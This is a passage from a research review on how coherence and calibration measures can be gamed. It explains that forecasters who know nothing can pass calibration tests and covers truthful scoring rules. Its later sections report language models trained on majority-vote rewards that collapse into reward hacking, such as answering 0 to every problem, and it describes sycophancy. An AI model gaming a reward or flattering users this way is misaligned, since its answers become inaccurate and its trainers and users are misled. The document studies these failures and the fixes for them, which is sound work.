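Coherence was also more a sign of knowing particular answers than of being a good judge in general. When Collins and colleagues weighted students' answers on one topic by the students' coherence on the other 59 topics, the improvement was small for questions asked apart and almost absent for questions asked together. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, likewise found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. In the turtle task, however, people's coherence on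 one kind of estimate helped predict their accuracy on another. That fits the causal route, since someone who can apply Bayes' theorem to one problem can usually apply it to the next.

### When anyone can be coherent

Some people are coherent only because they give the same answer to everything. In the turtle task, four participants answered 50% to every question. Their answers were perfectly coherent, and their average error was about 0.25. When Collins and colleagues gave nearly all the weight to the most coherent people, groups of 100 were sometimes less accurate than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four.

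General-knowledge questions have the same problem. Karvetski and colleagues found that weighting worked better when they ignored the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its denial must sum to 100%. People who have no idea can satisfy that rule by saying 50% twice. The rule about Armstrong and Aldrin catches them, but a student who is certain that Aldrin was first passes it. That student is as coherent as one who knows it was Armstrong, and no weighting formula can separate them.

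Rewarding people for coherence should therefore make it a weaker cue. Suppose 30 of 100 people know an answer, and all 30 are coherent. How much their coherence reveals depends on how many of the other 70 are coherent too. With invented but plausible numbers:

| Situation | Coherent people who know | Coherent people who don't | Share of coherent people who know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked apart | 30 | 7 | 81% |
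| Questions asked together | 30 | 42 | 42% |
| Reward makes everyone coherent | 30 | 70 | 30% |

In the last row, coherence is no sign of who knows the answer, because 30% of the whole group knows it anyway. The reward has removed the difference that the person combining the answers relied on, though nobody knows less than before. More consistent AI forecasters also tend to be more accurate, and the same could happen to them.

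The experiments that Collins and colleagues reanalysed do not test this prediction directly, because no participant earned a reward for being coherent. The closest test is the comparison between questions asked together and questions asked apart, which changed how easy it was to be coherent but not the incentive. Even that made coherence a noticeably weaker guide to accuracy. A direct test would pay some people for coherence, pay others a flat fee, and compare how well coherence predicts accuracy between the groups.

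Rewarding coherence could increase people's knowledge. If it leads them to learn Bayes' theorem, as the Canadian trainees did from their tutorial, they will solve more problems that require it. But it could also just teach them to answer 50% and 50%.

Collins and colleagues therefore recommend opposite ways of asking questions for the two routes. To have people combine known figures, the questions should make the rules as easy to see and follow as possible. To find out who knows the facts, it is better to spread related questions out and let people contradict themselves.

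## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a calibration test?

Rewarding coherence can make it useless as a sign of knowledge. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can also pass a calibration test, even though the test looks harder to fake because it compares forecasts with real outcomes. Such a forecaster can even score better than an honest expert.

### An honest expert loses to an empty forecaster

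Suppose 100 patients have different chances of having a disease, from 0.5% and 1.5% up to 99.5%, and an expert reports each chance exactly. If the evaluator groups forecasts by their exact value, each group holds one patient, who either has the disease or doesn't, so a correct forecast of 30.5% counts as an error of about 0.3 or 0.7. For a patient whose chance is p, the expected error is 2p(1 − p), which averages 0.33 over the 100 patients. A colleague who says 50% about everyone puts all 100 in one group, where about half will be ill, so the expected error is only 0.03.

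| Forecaster | ECE, exact values | ECE, ten bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Always 50% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.250 |
| Always 55% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.253 |

The expert ranks first only on the Brier score. Even the forecaster who always says 55%, which is too high on average, has a lower ECE than the expert.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give a similar example with chances between one third and two thirds. The honest expert's ECE is at least 0.33 however the events turn out, because every forecast is at least that far from both 0 and 1. They also prove that replacing every forecast with the average of them all never increases the measured error, whether it is measured by ECE or by the standard alternatives.

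Binning reduces the honest expert's calibration error, but the error is still larger than the constant forecaster's. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show that with n events and m bins the expert's error is proportional to √(m/n), while the constant forecaster's is proportional to 1/√n. With ten bins, the expert's error is therefore about three times as large. With 10,000 patients, the two errors would be about 0.01 and 0.003, a gap that hardly matters, whereas without bins the expert's error would stay at 0.33. The number of bins can also change which models look best. Lu and colleagues trained image classifiers of one design on different subsets of the data. Under the usual measure, the relationship between the classifiers' calibration error and their predictive quality reversed when the number of bins went from 5 to 2,000.

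Philosophers raised this objection long before anyone applied ECE to neural networks. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, Seidenfeld (1985) argued that scoring forecasters on calibration over a short run gives them a reason to hedge. The share of ill people in a large group is easier to predict than whether one patient is ill, so a doctor who wants a good score may ignore what she knows about the patient and report the group's rate. Over the long run, Seidenfeld thought, calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since each is almost certain that she will be calibrated.

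### Becoming calibrated on any sequence

The forecaster who always says 50% needs to know the base rate. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who sees only past outcomes can become calibrated on any sequence of events, provided they randomise their forecasts.

The proof treats forecasting as a game. Each day the forecaster announces a chance of rain, and an imaginary opponent, the rainmaker, decides whether it rains. The rainmaker knows the forecaster's method and the whole record so far, and may choose the weather to make the forecaster fail the calibration test.

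A forecaster who never randomises fails the test, because the rainmaker can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that the average gap between forecasts and frequencies is then at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster can avoid this by picking each forecast at random, say 30% or 60% with equal probability, so that the rainmaker has to choose the weather without knowing the forecast.

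Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, sets out the shortest proof that such a method exists:

1. Allow only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and fix the number of days. Each player then has a finite number of strategies.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any odds it uses. The forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest 10%.
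3. This forecaster says 70% only when the chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck should shift the frequency of rain by no more than about five points, so it rains on 60% to 80% of those days. The calibration error is at most ten points.
4. Every strategy of the rainmaker therefore has a good reply. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the forecaster must also have a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.

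The last step takes us from a forecaster who knows everything about the rainmaker to one who knows nothing, with the same guarantee of calibration. A step like this is usually a mistake. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of every child. The step is valid here because the game is finite and the players can randomise.

The result seemed so unlikely that several journals rejected it without review, saying it "cannot be true". Foster and Vohra had a technical report in 1991 but did not publish the result until 1998.

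Hart shows that reducing the expected error to 1/N takes at most N³ days, which means 1,000 days for ten percentage points and a million days for one point. These limits are so long because the guarantee has to hold against a hostile opponent. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, and a forecaster who roughly knows the base rate can look calibrated much sooner.

Forecasts calibrated in this way may be as uninformative as the doctor's 50% for every unborn child. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on the rainy days and 0% on the sunny ones, while another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

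### Stricter tests, and how to pass them

An evaluator could catch the second forecaster by looking only at days that follow a dry day. It rains on all of them, so a forecast of 50% is wrong. Foster and Vohra (2011) call such an instruction a checking rule in *Calibration*, their survey of this research. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can eventually satisfy any set of checking rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, for every sequence of outcomes. Such a set can include every rule that a computer program could apply.

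To be calibrated both after dry days and after wet days, the forecaster has to learn that dry and wet days alternate, so finding patterns in past outcomes helps a forecaster pass. But an expert who sees a storm on the radar knows something that the record of wet and dry days does not contain, and a forecaster who has only that record may pass as well as the expert.

Sandroni proved a much broader theorem in the same year. It covers any test that meets three conditions:

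- The test gives its verdict by a fixed date.
- It uses only the forecasts that the person made and what then happened.
- It is very likely to pass someone who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are.

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass any such test on every sequence with the same high probability. As before, someone who knew the rainmaker's odds would pass, so there must be a single strategy that passes whatever those odds are. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a mixture of the tests the evaluator might use.

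Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni then dropped the requirement that the test end by a fixed date. Their result covers tests in which passing a forecaster can take forever, as long as any failure comes after a finite time. The test's verdict must not depend on what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different. Eran Shmaya later showed that the result holds even if failure can also take forever.

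Evaluators can keep an ignorant forecaster from being sure of passing if they give up one of these conditions. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a test that examines the whole forecasting method, including forecasts for weather that never occurred. No ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing it, but exposing one may take an extremely long time. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues assume that the weather follows a pattern people can learn from data. Forecasters must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make sharp predictions. This test screens out ignorant forecasters, but it might fail an honest expert if the weather doesn't follow such a pattern.

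The theorems also prove only that a winning strategy exists, and it may be impractical to use. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, and many encryption systems depend on that being hard. The results on broad classes of test are therefore less alarming in practice than those on calibration alone, where forecasting the base rate is often enough to pass.

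### Cancelling earlier errors

Forecasters who do know something can use their knowledge to make their record look better calibrated. If it has rained on 80% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, they can bring that 80% down toward 70% by also saying 70% on a few days that are certain to be dry.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this works perfectly. Events come in threes. The first is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens, and the forecaster knows this. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 such rounds, the coin will probably not land heads exactly 50 times, so the honest forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.013.

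A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin. If it lands heads, they say 50% again for the event that never happens. If it lands tails, they say 50% for the event that always happens. Exactly half of the events they put at 50% then occur, so their ECE is zero. But their Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083, because in every round they gave a 50% chance to an event whose outcome was certain. This is worse than a cosmetic improvement, because the forecasts become less accurate as measured calibration improves.

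The incentive also arises outside contrived cases. Haghtalab and colleagues studied smooth calibration error, a variant of ECE that treats 70% and 71% as almost the same forecast. They proved that a strategic forecaster can get a much lower error than an honest one on any large enough set of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

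Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises the expected error, at least approximately, by reporting them. A measure that gives everyone zero is truthful, so a useful measure must also be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's error shrinks towards zero as events accumulate, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, since someone who correctly gives every fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always score 0.25.

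One proposed measure calculates smooth calibration error on a random selection of about half the events and averages the result over all possible selections. Forecasters can't know which of their earlier errors will count, so they gain little by trying to cancel them with later forecasts. An honest forecaster's expected error on this measure is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any forecaster could achieve.

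Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, wanted a low error to also guarantee that people who use the forecasts do almost as well as they would have by acting on the base rate. Qiao and Zhao proved that no complete measure with this guarantee can be truthful in every situation. The difficulty is that a tiny change in the forecast can reverse a decision that depends on a threshold, like that of the shop owner who moves stock whenever a flood is more than 15% likely. Their measure, subsampled step calibration, is truthful up to a fixed multiple when events are independent, and nearly so when a little random noise keeps the true probabilities from falling exactly on a threshold.

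Hartline and colleagues found an exactly truthful measure for an easier setting, where the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. They pick a random cut-off and divide the forecasts into a low group and a high group. In each group they subtract the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts, and square the difference. They add the two squares, divide by T², where T is the number of events, and average over all cut-offs. If the events are independent, the expected result splits into two parts:

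expected error = error measured against the true probabilities + Σ p(1 − p)/T²

Honest reporting makes the first part zero. The second part is luck, and the forecaster's answers can't change it. In ordinary ECE, however, the amount of luck in the score depends on how the answers fall into groups, which is why coarse answers look better.

This truthful measure gives experts no reason to hide what they know, but it still does little to reward knowledge. On the 100 patients, the honest expert's expected error is about 0.0017. The forecaster who always says 55% gets 0.0042 and now loses. But the forecaster who always says 50% also gets 0.0017, because 50% is correct on average and all the patients fall into one group. If the patients are a random sample, the expert wins, but the margin shrinks as the sample grows.

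Researchers usually check whether a language model's top answer is right, which creates another way to cheat. Lu and colleagues show that a model can sometimes lower its expected error by presenting a less likely answer as its top answer, even under a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no events. They restore truthfulness by adding a very small penalty for wrong answers.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasts come one at a time, no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful, even for independent events. Suppose a forecaster honestly gives ten fair coins a 50% chance of heads, all ten land tails, and ten certain events follow. If the forecaster keeps saying 50%, half of the 20 events will have happened, which makes a perfectly calibrated record. The chance of ten tails is only 1 in 1,024, but when it happens,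 a measure that rewards calibrated records gives the forecaster a better score for lying.

The same researchers show that the gain from lying can be tiny. They subtract an allowance for bad luck from an ordinary calibration error and add a small Brier penalty. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the lowest possible by a proportion that shrinks almost exponentially as the number of events grows.

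| Measure | When forecasts are made | Is honesty the best policy? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | either | no | an honest expert can lose to an empty forecaster |
| Brier score | either | yes, exactly | does not isolate calibration |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024 | one at a time | within a fixed multiple | exact truthfulness, and any guarantee for users |
| Qiao and Zhao, 2025 | one at a time | within a fixed multiple for independent events | truthfulness in the worst case |
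| Hartline and colleagues, 2025 | all at once | yes, exactly | cases where the forecaster sees earlier outcomes |
| Gokul and colleagues, 2026 | one at a time | almost exactly | a tiny gain from lying remains |

### Scores that also reward information

Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that evaluators should judge experts by the Brier score because, by the 1998 theorem, anyone can make their calibration error as small as they like. They also show that an outsider who doesn't know the subject can correct an expert's calibration as the forecasts come in. The outsider replaces each forecast with how often events have happened so far when the expert gave that same forecast. In the long run, the outsider's Brier score is at least as good as the expert's would be without the calibration error.

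A Brier score still can't show whether a single forecaster knows all there is to know. A score of 0.25 is the best possible for fair coins but poor for weather that alternates. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that the evaluator would need to know in advance how predictable the events are to tell the difference. Proper scoring rules are better suited to comparing forecasters.

Ignorant forecasters are much easier to expose when they are tested against informed rivals. Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast their rivals make. If it rains on 90% of the days when A says 50% and B says 90%, A fails. These tests work because the ignorant forecaster doesn't know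 what the rival will say, but they require someone who is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if none of the experts knows the truth, they can, without colluding, produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify an informed expert.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, object that proper scoring rules reward honesty, which is different from quality. In their example, two experts each forecast rain on 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the others. On the scale used here, the second expert gets a better Brier score than the first, 0.09 against 0.17, despite being badly calibrated.

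Nane and Cooke treat this as a warning, but the better Brier score seems right for the second expert, who knows far more about rain and whose only fault is reporting it badly. The outsider's correction would lower that expert's score to about 0.01. The warning does apply to users who take the numbers at face value, as the shop owner does.

Roger Cooke's method, the Classical Model, scores calibration and informativeness separately. Experts answer questions to which the analyst knows the answers, giving three figures for each quantity: a low one that they think has a 5% chance of being above the true value, a middle one, and a high one that they think has a 5% chance of being below it. The calibration score, called statistical accuracy, is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by luck alone, show a mismatch between stated probabilities and outcomes at least as large as the one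 observed. The informativeness score measures how narrowly the expert concentrates the probability, compared with spreading it evenly over a wide range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

Statistical accuracy dominates the product. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's ranges miss the true answer twice, once on each side, and the other eight true answers are split evenly above and below the expert's middle figures. That expert's statistical accuracy is 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, with ranges that miss six times, three on each side, and has a statistical accuracy of 0.002. The second expert would need to be more than 400 times as informative as the first to get the same weight.

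The method therefore guards well against empty answers only when experts are about equally well calibrated. Someone who gives absurdly wide ranges that always contain the truth, and whose middle figures are too high half the time, gets a statistical accuracy of 0.55. If their informativeness is 0.2 and the overconfident expert's is 2, their weights are 0.11 and 0.004, so the person who said almost nothing counts about 30 times as much. The informativeness score does penalise very wide ranges, a trick open to the Canadian analysts in the calibration course because the researchers scored their ranges only by whether they contained the truth.

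Nane and Cooke applied the method to 526 experts from 49 studies. When they gave every expert in a study equal weight, the combined forecasts had a median statistical accuracy of 0.29 and a median informativeness of 0.49. Weighting by performance, without a cut-off, raised these to 0.39 and 0.71. They used the same questions to set the weights and test the result, so the gain in statistical accuracy would probably be somewhat smaller on new questions. An expert's statistical accuracy was only weakly related to how close their middle figures came to the truth. Its rank correlation with percentage error was −0.25.

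## What do language models learn when consistency is rewarded?

Rewarding people for coherence should make coherence a weaker sign of knowledge. Researchers have in effect tested this with language models, because several training methods reward a model for agreeing with itself. Accuracy often rises at first, sometimes by a lot, but on large sets of questions it then tends to fall while the model's agreement with itself keeps rising.

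### Rewarding the commonest answer

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same maths problem on different tries. Asking many times and taking the most common answer is usually more accurate than asking once. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this vote into a reward. Without ever being given the true answer, the program collects 64 answers to each problem and treats the most common one as correct. It then trains the model on 32 of them, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the vote and 0 for the rest. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely.

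On a single question, the effect is easy to calculate. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that a complete update multiplies the odds of the commonest answer by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly the training resists moving away from the earlier model. Suppose the factor is 2, and the model starts by giving one answer 40% of the time and another 35%:

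| Updates | Commonest answer | Runner-up | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 4 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 91% when the most common answer is right and falls from 35% to 5% when the second most common answer is right, but the model receives the same reward in both cases.

He and colleagues prove that the most common answer's share approaches 100%, provided that the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its share. Real updates are only partial, so the share rises more slowly, but it still rises. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already argued that this reward drives a model towards its own most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. They also pointed out that a model could get a perfect score more easily by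 answering "0" to every maths problem.

### Large gains at first

The early results were nevertheless impressive. Zuo and colleagues report these accuracies for two of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 12.9% → 40.2% | 26.9% → 46.7% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 35.6% → 68.1% | 57.8% → 69.1% |
| MATH-500 (mixed maths problems) | 46.7% → 83.4% | 82.3% → 89.3% |
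| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% → 27.7% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The models trained on the test questions without seeing the answers. Training the first model on one test also improved its results on the others. In a run with a smaller model, the accuracy of a single answer ended more than 20 points above what the original model had achieved by voting. If training had only pushed the model towards the answer that won the first vote on each question, accuracy could not have risen above that voting score, so the winning answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions.

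The calculation for a single question leaves out effects on other questions. A model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one can affect the others. He and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original method, tested an extreme case by training a model on 32 problems for which almost all the first votes were wrong. After 100 steps the vote was wrong on every problem, yet the model improved on two separate sets of competition problems. It probably picked up general habits, such as finishing its reasoning and stating an answer in the required form, since rewards for incorrect answers can't have taught it correct ones.

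Such habits probably explain part of the gains that Zuo and colleagues found. Before training, one small model scored 26% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% on those of medium difficulty, which would be odd if difficulty were the main obstacle. Training raised these scores to 71% and 76%. It also shortened the average answer to the easiest problems from about 2,300 tokens (pieces of words) to about 600. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the earlier ones may have been cut off before they were finished.

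Models that already follow instructions have less to gain in this way. When Zhang and colleagues applied the majority-vote reward to an instruction-trained Qwen model of similar size, its MATH-500 score rose only from 76.4% to 78.2%, the same score it reached when trained on the true answers. Much of the early improvement is therefore closer to better reporting than to new knowledge. Format is unlikely to explain all of it, though, because two reasoning models that had already had extensive training both gained about 10 points when Zuo and colleagues tested them.

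Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong votes do less harm than one might expect because a wrong answer that differs from the wrong winner still correctly gets 0. On AIME, the first votes were right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct because the model's mistakes were so scattered. But the model was right only 13% of the time, so giving 0 to every answer would already have made 87% of the rewards correct. The protection also depends on the wrong answers differing from one another, and training removes that disagreement. Once eight answers in ten share the same mistake, at least those eight get the wrong reward.

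### The same answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the larger maths model on three collections of problems and tested it on other problems. Peak accuracy was about double the starting level with all three collections, and with two of them it matched the accuracy reached by training on true answers. The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,400 problems, many of them hard. With DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write almost random text followed by nearly the same answer whatever the question.

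He et al. found the same rise and fall with a different model. They tuned the settings of five methods, most of which reward a model's confidence instead of its votes, and nearly every version eventually got worse. The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed a model giving the answer that Zhang and colleagues had warned about. They trained a small Qwen model on science questions, rewarding it for matching the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model answered 0 to two unrelated problems, even though it had correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sucrose should be dissolved in 100 grams of water for one and derived the right formula for a wheel's top speed for the other. It received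 the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

The model could still do the science, so the reward had damaged its answers more than its knowledge. Consistent with this, *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained by majority vote on maths did about as well on programming and general-knowledge tests after their collapse as before it. The model that wrote random text seems to have deteriorated further. Both outcomes are worse than cosmetic improvement, because the answers became less accurate as the score rose.

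*From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a Qwen model on AIME problems and found that its repeated answers came to agree much faster when it was rewarded for matching the majority answer than when it was rewarded for matching the true one. The faster agreement did not make the model more accurate. After this kind of training, nine matching answers out of ten are weaker evidence that the answer is correct than they were before. This matters because many people treat agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence.

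### What keeps the training useful

Training on a small set of questions is less likely to cause collapse. When He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 problems, they found no collapse, but they always found it with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives consistent answers to every question, so the reward stops changing it. On a large set, the model keeps seeing new questions, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes the easiest way to earn the reward. Set size may partly explain why Zuo and colleagues saw steady gains, since their tests had at most 500 questions.

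Shafayat and colleagues tried three other remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems with known answers.
- They took all the votes from the original model and kept them fixed. The results were about as good and much more stable.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing those with the most one-sided votes worked, so this needed no true answers.

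The second result counts against Zuo and colleagues' claim in *TTRL* that the model keeps improving because its votes improve along with it. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, updating the votes did little except add instability.

The model's prior knowledge matters more than any of these settings. Of the models that Rahman and colleagues compared, only the one specialised in maths improved reliably when trained on majority votes. A Llama model, made by Meta, got worse at maths while its reward rose. Before the reward training, the researchers then trained another Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on about 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning that ended in the correct answer. With both preparations, majority-vote training produced substantial gains. The gains were modest with the worked reasoning alone, and training on final solutions without the reasoning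 failed. So the method worked once outside material, which included correct answers, had taught the model to reason through maths problems.

He and colleagues found that the collapse can help in choosing which model to train. The longer a model lasts before it collapses, the more it tends to gain from training on true answers. Measuring how long a model lasts takes less than a fifth of the computation of a full training run.

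Another remedy is to check a model's answers against something other than more of its answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking the work with a tool can overturn it. In a study by He and colleagues, a model checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles that require combining numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution to such a puzzle is much easier than finding one. The model began to exploit its own checks after about 200 steps, but the checks recovered, and its true accuracy kept rising.

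### Looking for the truth inside a model

An earlier method looked for consistency in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and recorded the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads each one. A probe, which is a small classifier, turns these numbers into probabilities. Its training loss has two parts:

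loss = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first part of the loss is the simplest consistency check, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one. The second part penalizes answers of 50% and 50%, which would pass that check. That pair has a loss of 0.25, while 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.01.

The probe was built in the hope that few things besides truth would behave so consistently inside a model. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, although it was trained without the correct answers.

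Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. It can track any yes-or-no property of the question instead, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives 100% to "yes" and 0% to "no" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is always zero. The loss is then zero, which is the lowest possible, even for a probe that tracks the truth perfectly.

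The proof assumes a probe that can compute any property, but real probes are much simpler and can only find what the model already represents in a simple form. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the proof. In one, the researchers added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and the probe often learned to tell the two words apart instead of telling good reviews from bad ones. In another, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe tended to predict Alice's opinion. Both properties were prominent in the text, and the loss did not favor the truth over either of them.

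*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer kind of consistency. It searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", in which the model can predict each label well from all the others. It also applies a few logical rules, for instance that two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct. The researchers then train the model on these labels. On tests of mathematical correctness, common misconceptions and helpfulness, this worked about as well as training on true labels and better than training on labels from paid annotators.

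These gains are real, because the researchers measured them against answers that the method never used. But they depend on the right concept already being present and prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues show this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no information about which preference they had chosen, and the method did no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues' objection applies here too. If the labels "banana" and "shed" predict one another as well as "true" and "false" do, mutual prediction can't identify which pair the user wanted.

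### Rewarding consistent reasoning

The model that calculated 68.4 grams and answered 0 would have failed a check that compared its reasoning with its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues based a reward on this idea. They split each solution into steps and measured how likely the model found each candidate answer after each step. The reward is high if the solution's final answer is the most likely one at most steps, and low if another answer is still more likely near the end. On the MMLU exam, the final answer was the most likely one at 82% of steps on average in correct solutions, compared with 24% in incorrect ones.

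The training gains were small. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for majority voting and 67.4% for one standard method that uses true answers. The lead over majority voting amounts to two of the 500 questions. The new reward stayed accurate for longer during training, but in principle a model could earn it by choosing an answer at the first step and never changing it. Zhang and colleagues also add a bonus for exploring less predictable reasoning, because their reward compares different answers and a model's answers can become more alike during training.

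*CLARity* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for consistent reasoning with a reward for correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers had found that rewarding only the answers could raise accuracy while making the reasoning less logical, since a model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. Their method, which uses a small language model to judge consistency, improved consistency by 16.5% and accuracy by 7.5% over the methods they compared it with. The reward for correct answers limits the harm that consistent but empty reasoning could do, much as adding the Brier score to a calibration penalty limits the harm from empty calibration.

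*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score other models' answers. Removing the question barely changed the scores, but altering the numbers in a solution or disrupting the order of its steps changed them a lot. A reward model that gives nearly the same scores without the question is mostly checking whether a solution is internally consistent, so it could give a high score to a consistent solution to the wrong problem.

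### When consistency is the goal

Users sometimes want consistency. If someone asks a model a factual question and adds "I think the answer is Sydney", the remark shouldn't change the answer. Models often change their answer to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore such remarks. They record a model's answer to the plain question, add the misleading remark, and train the model to give the same answer as before. A second version trains the model to keep its internal activity the same when the remark is added. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well.

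A model that knows Australia's capital is Canberra gives more accurate answers once it stops saying Sydney to please users, although it knows no more than before. But consistency training can only preserve the answer the model would have given without the user's remark. If the model believes the capital is Sydney, it will learn to say so to everyone, including a user who correctly suggests Canberra. The method therefore suits teaching models to ignore remarks that carry no information, and someone has to decide beforehand which remarks those are.

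### When agreement carries information

A vote can be wrong for two reasons, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate mathematically. The sample may be unlucky, or the model's commonest answer may itself be wrong. More answers cure only the first problem. On a question with two possible answers, the chance that the vote is right depends on how often a single answer is:

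| Single answer is right | Vote of 11 is right | Vote of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues' training method relies less on close votes, and it matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But it doesn't protect against a decisive majority for a wrong answer, which looks as reliable as one for a correct answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, mentions a safeguard that activates when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

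With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any other. It can still lose on hard problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority may share a systematic mistake, or that correct solutions may be too varied to win.

Agreement is therefore informative when the right answer is already the most common one and the errors are independent enough to cancel out. Repeated answers from one model are only partly independent. They vary by chance, but a false belief that the model learned in training will appear in most of them. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Training on the votes then reduces whatever independence there was. Someone who asked the collapsed model the sucrose question 101 times would have got 0 grams every time and learned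 no more than from asking once.

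## Do language-model forecasters predict better when made more consistent?

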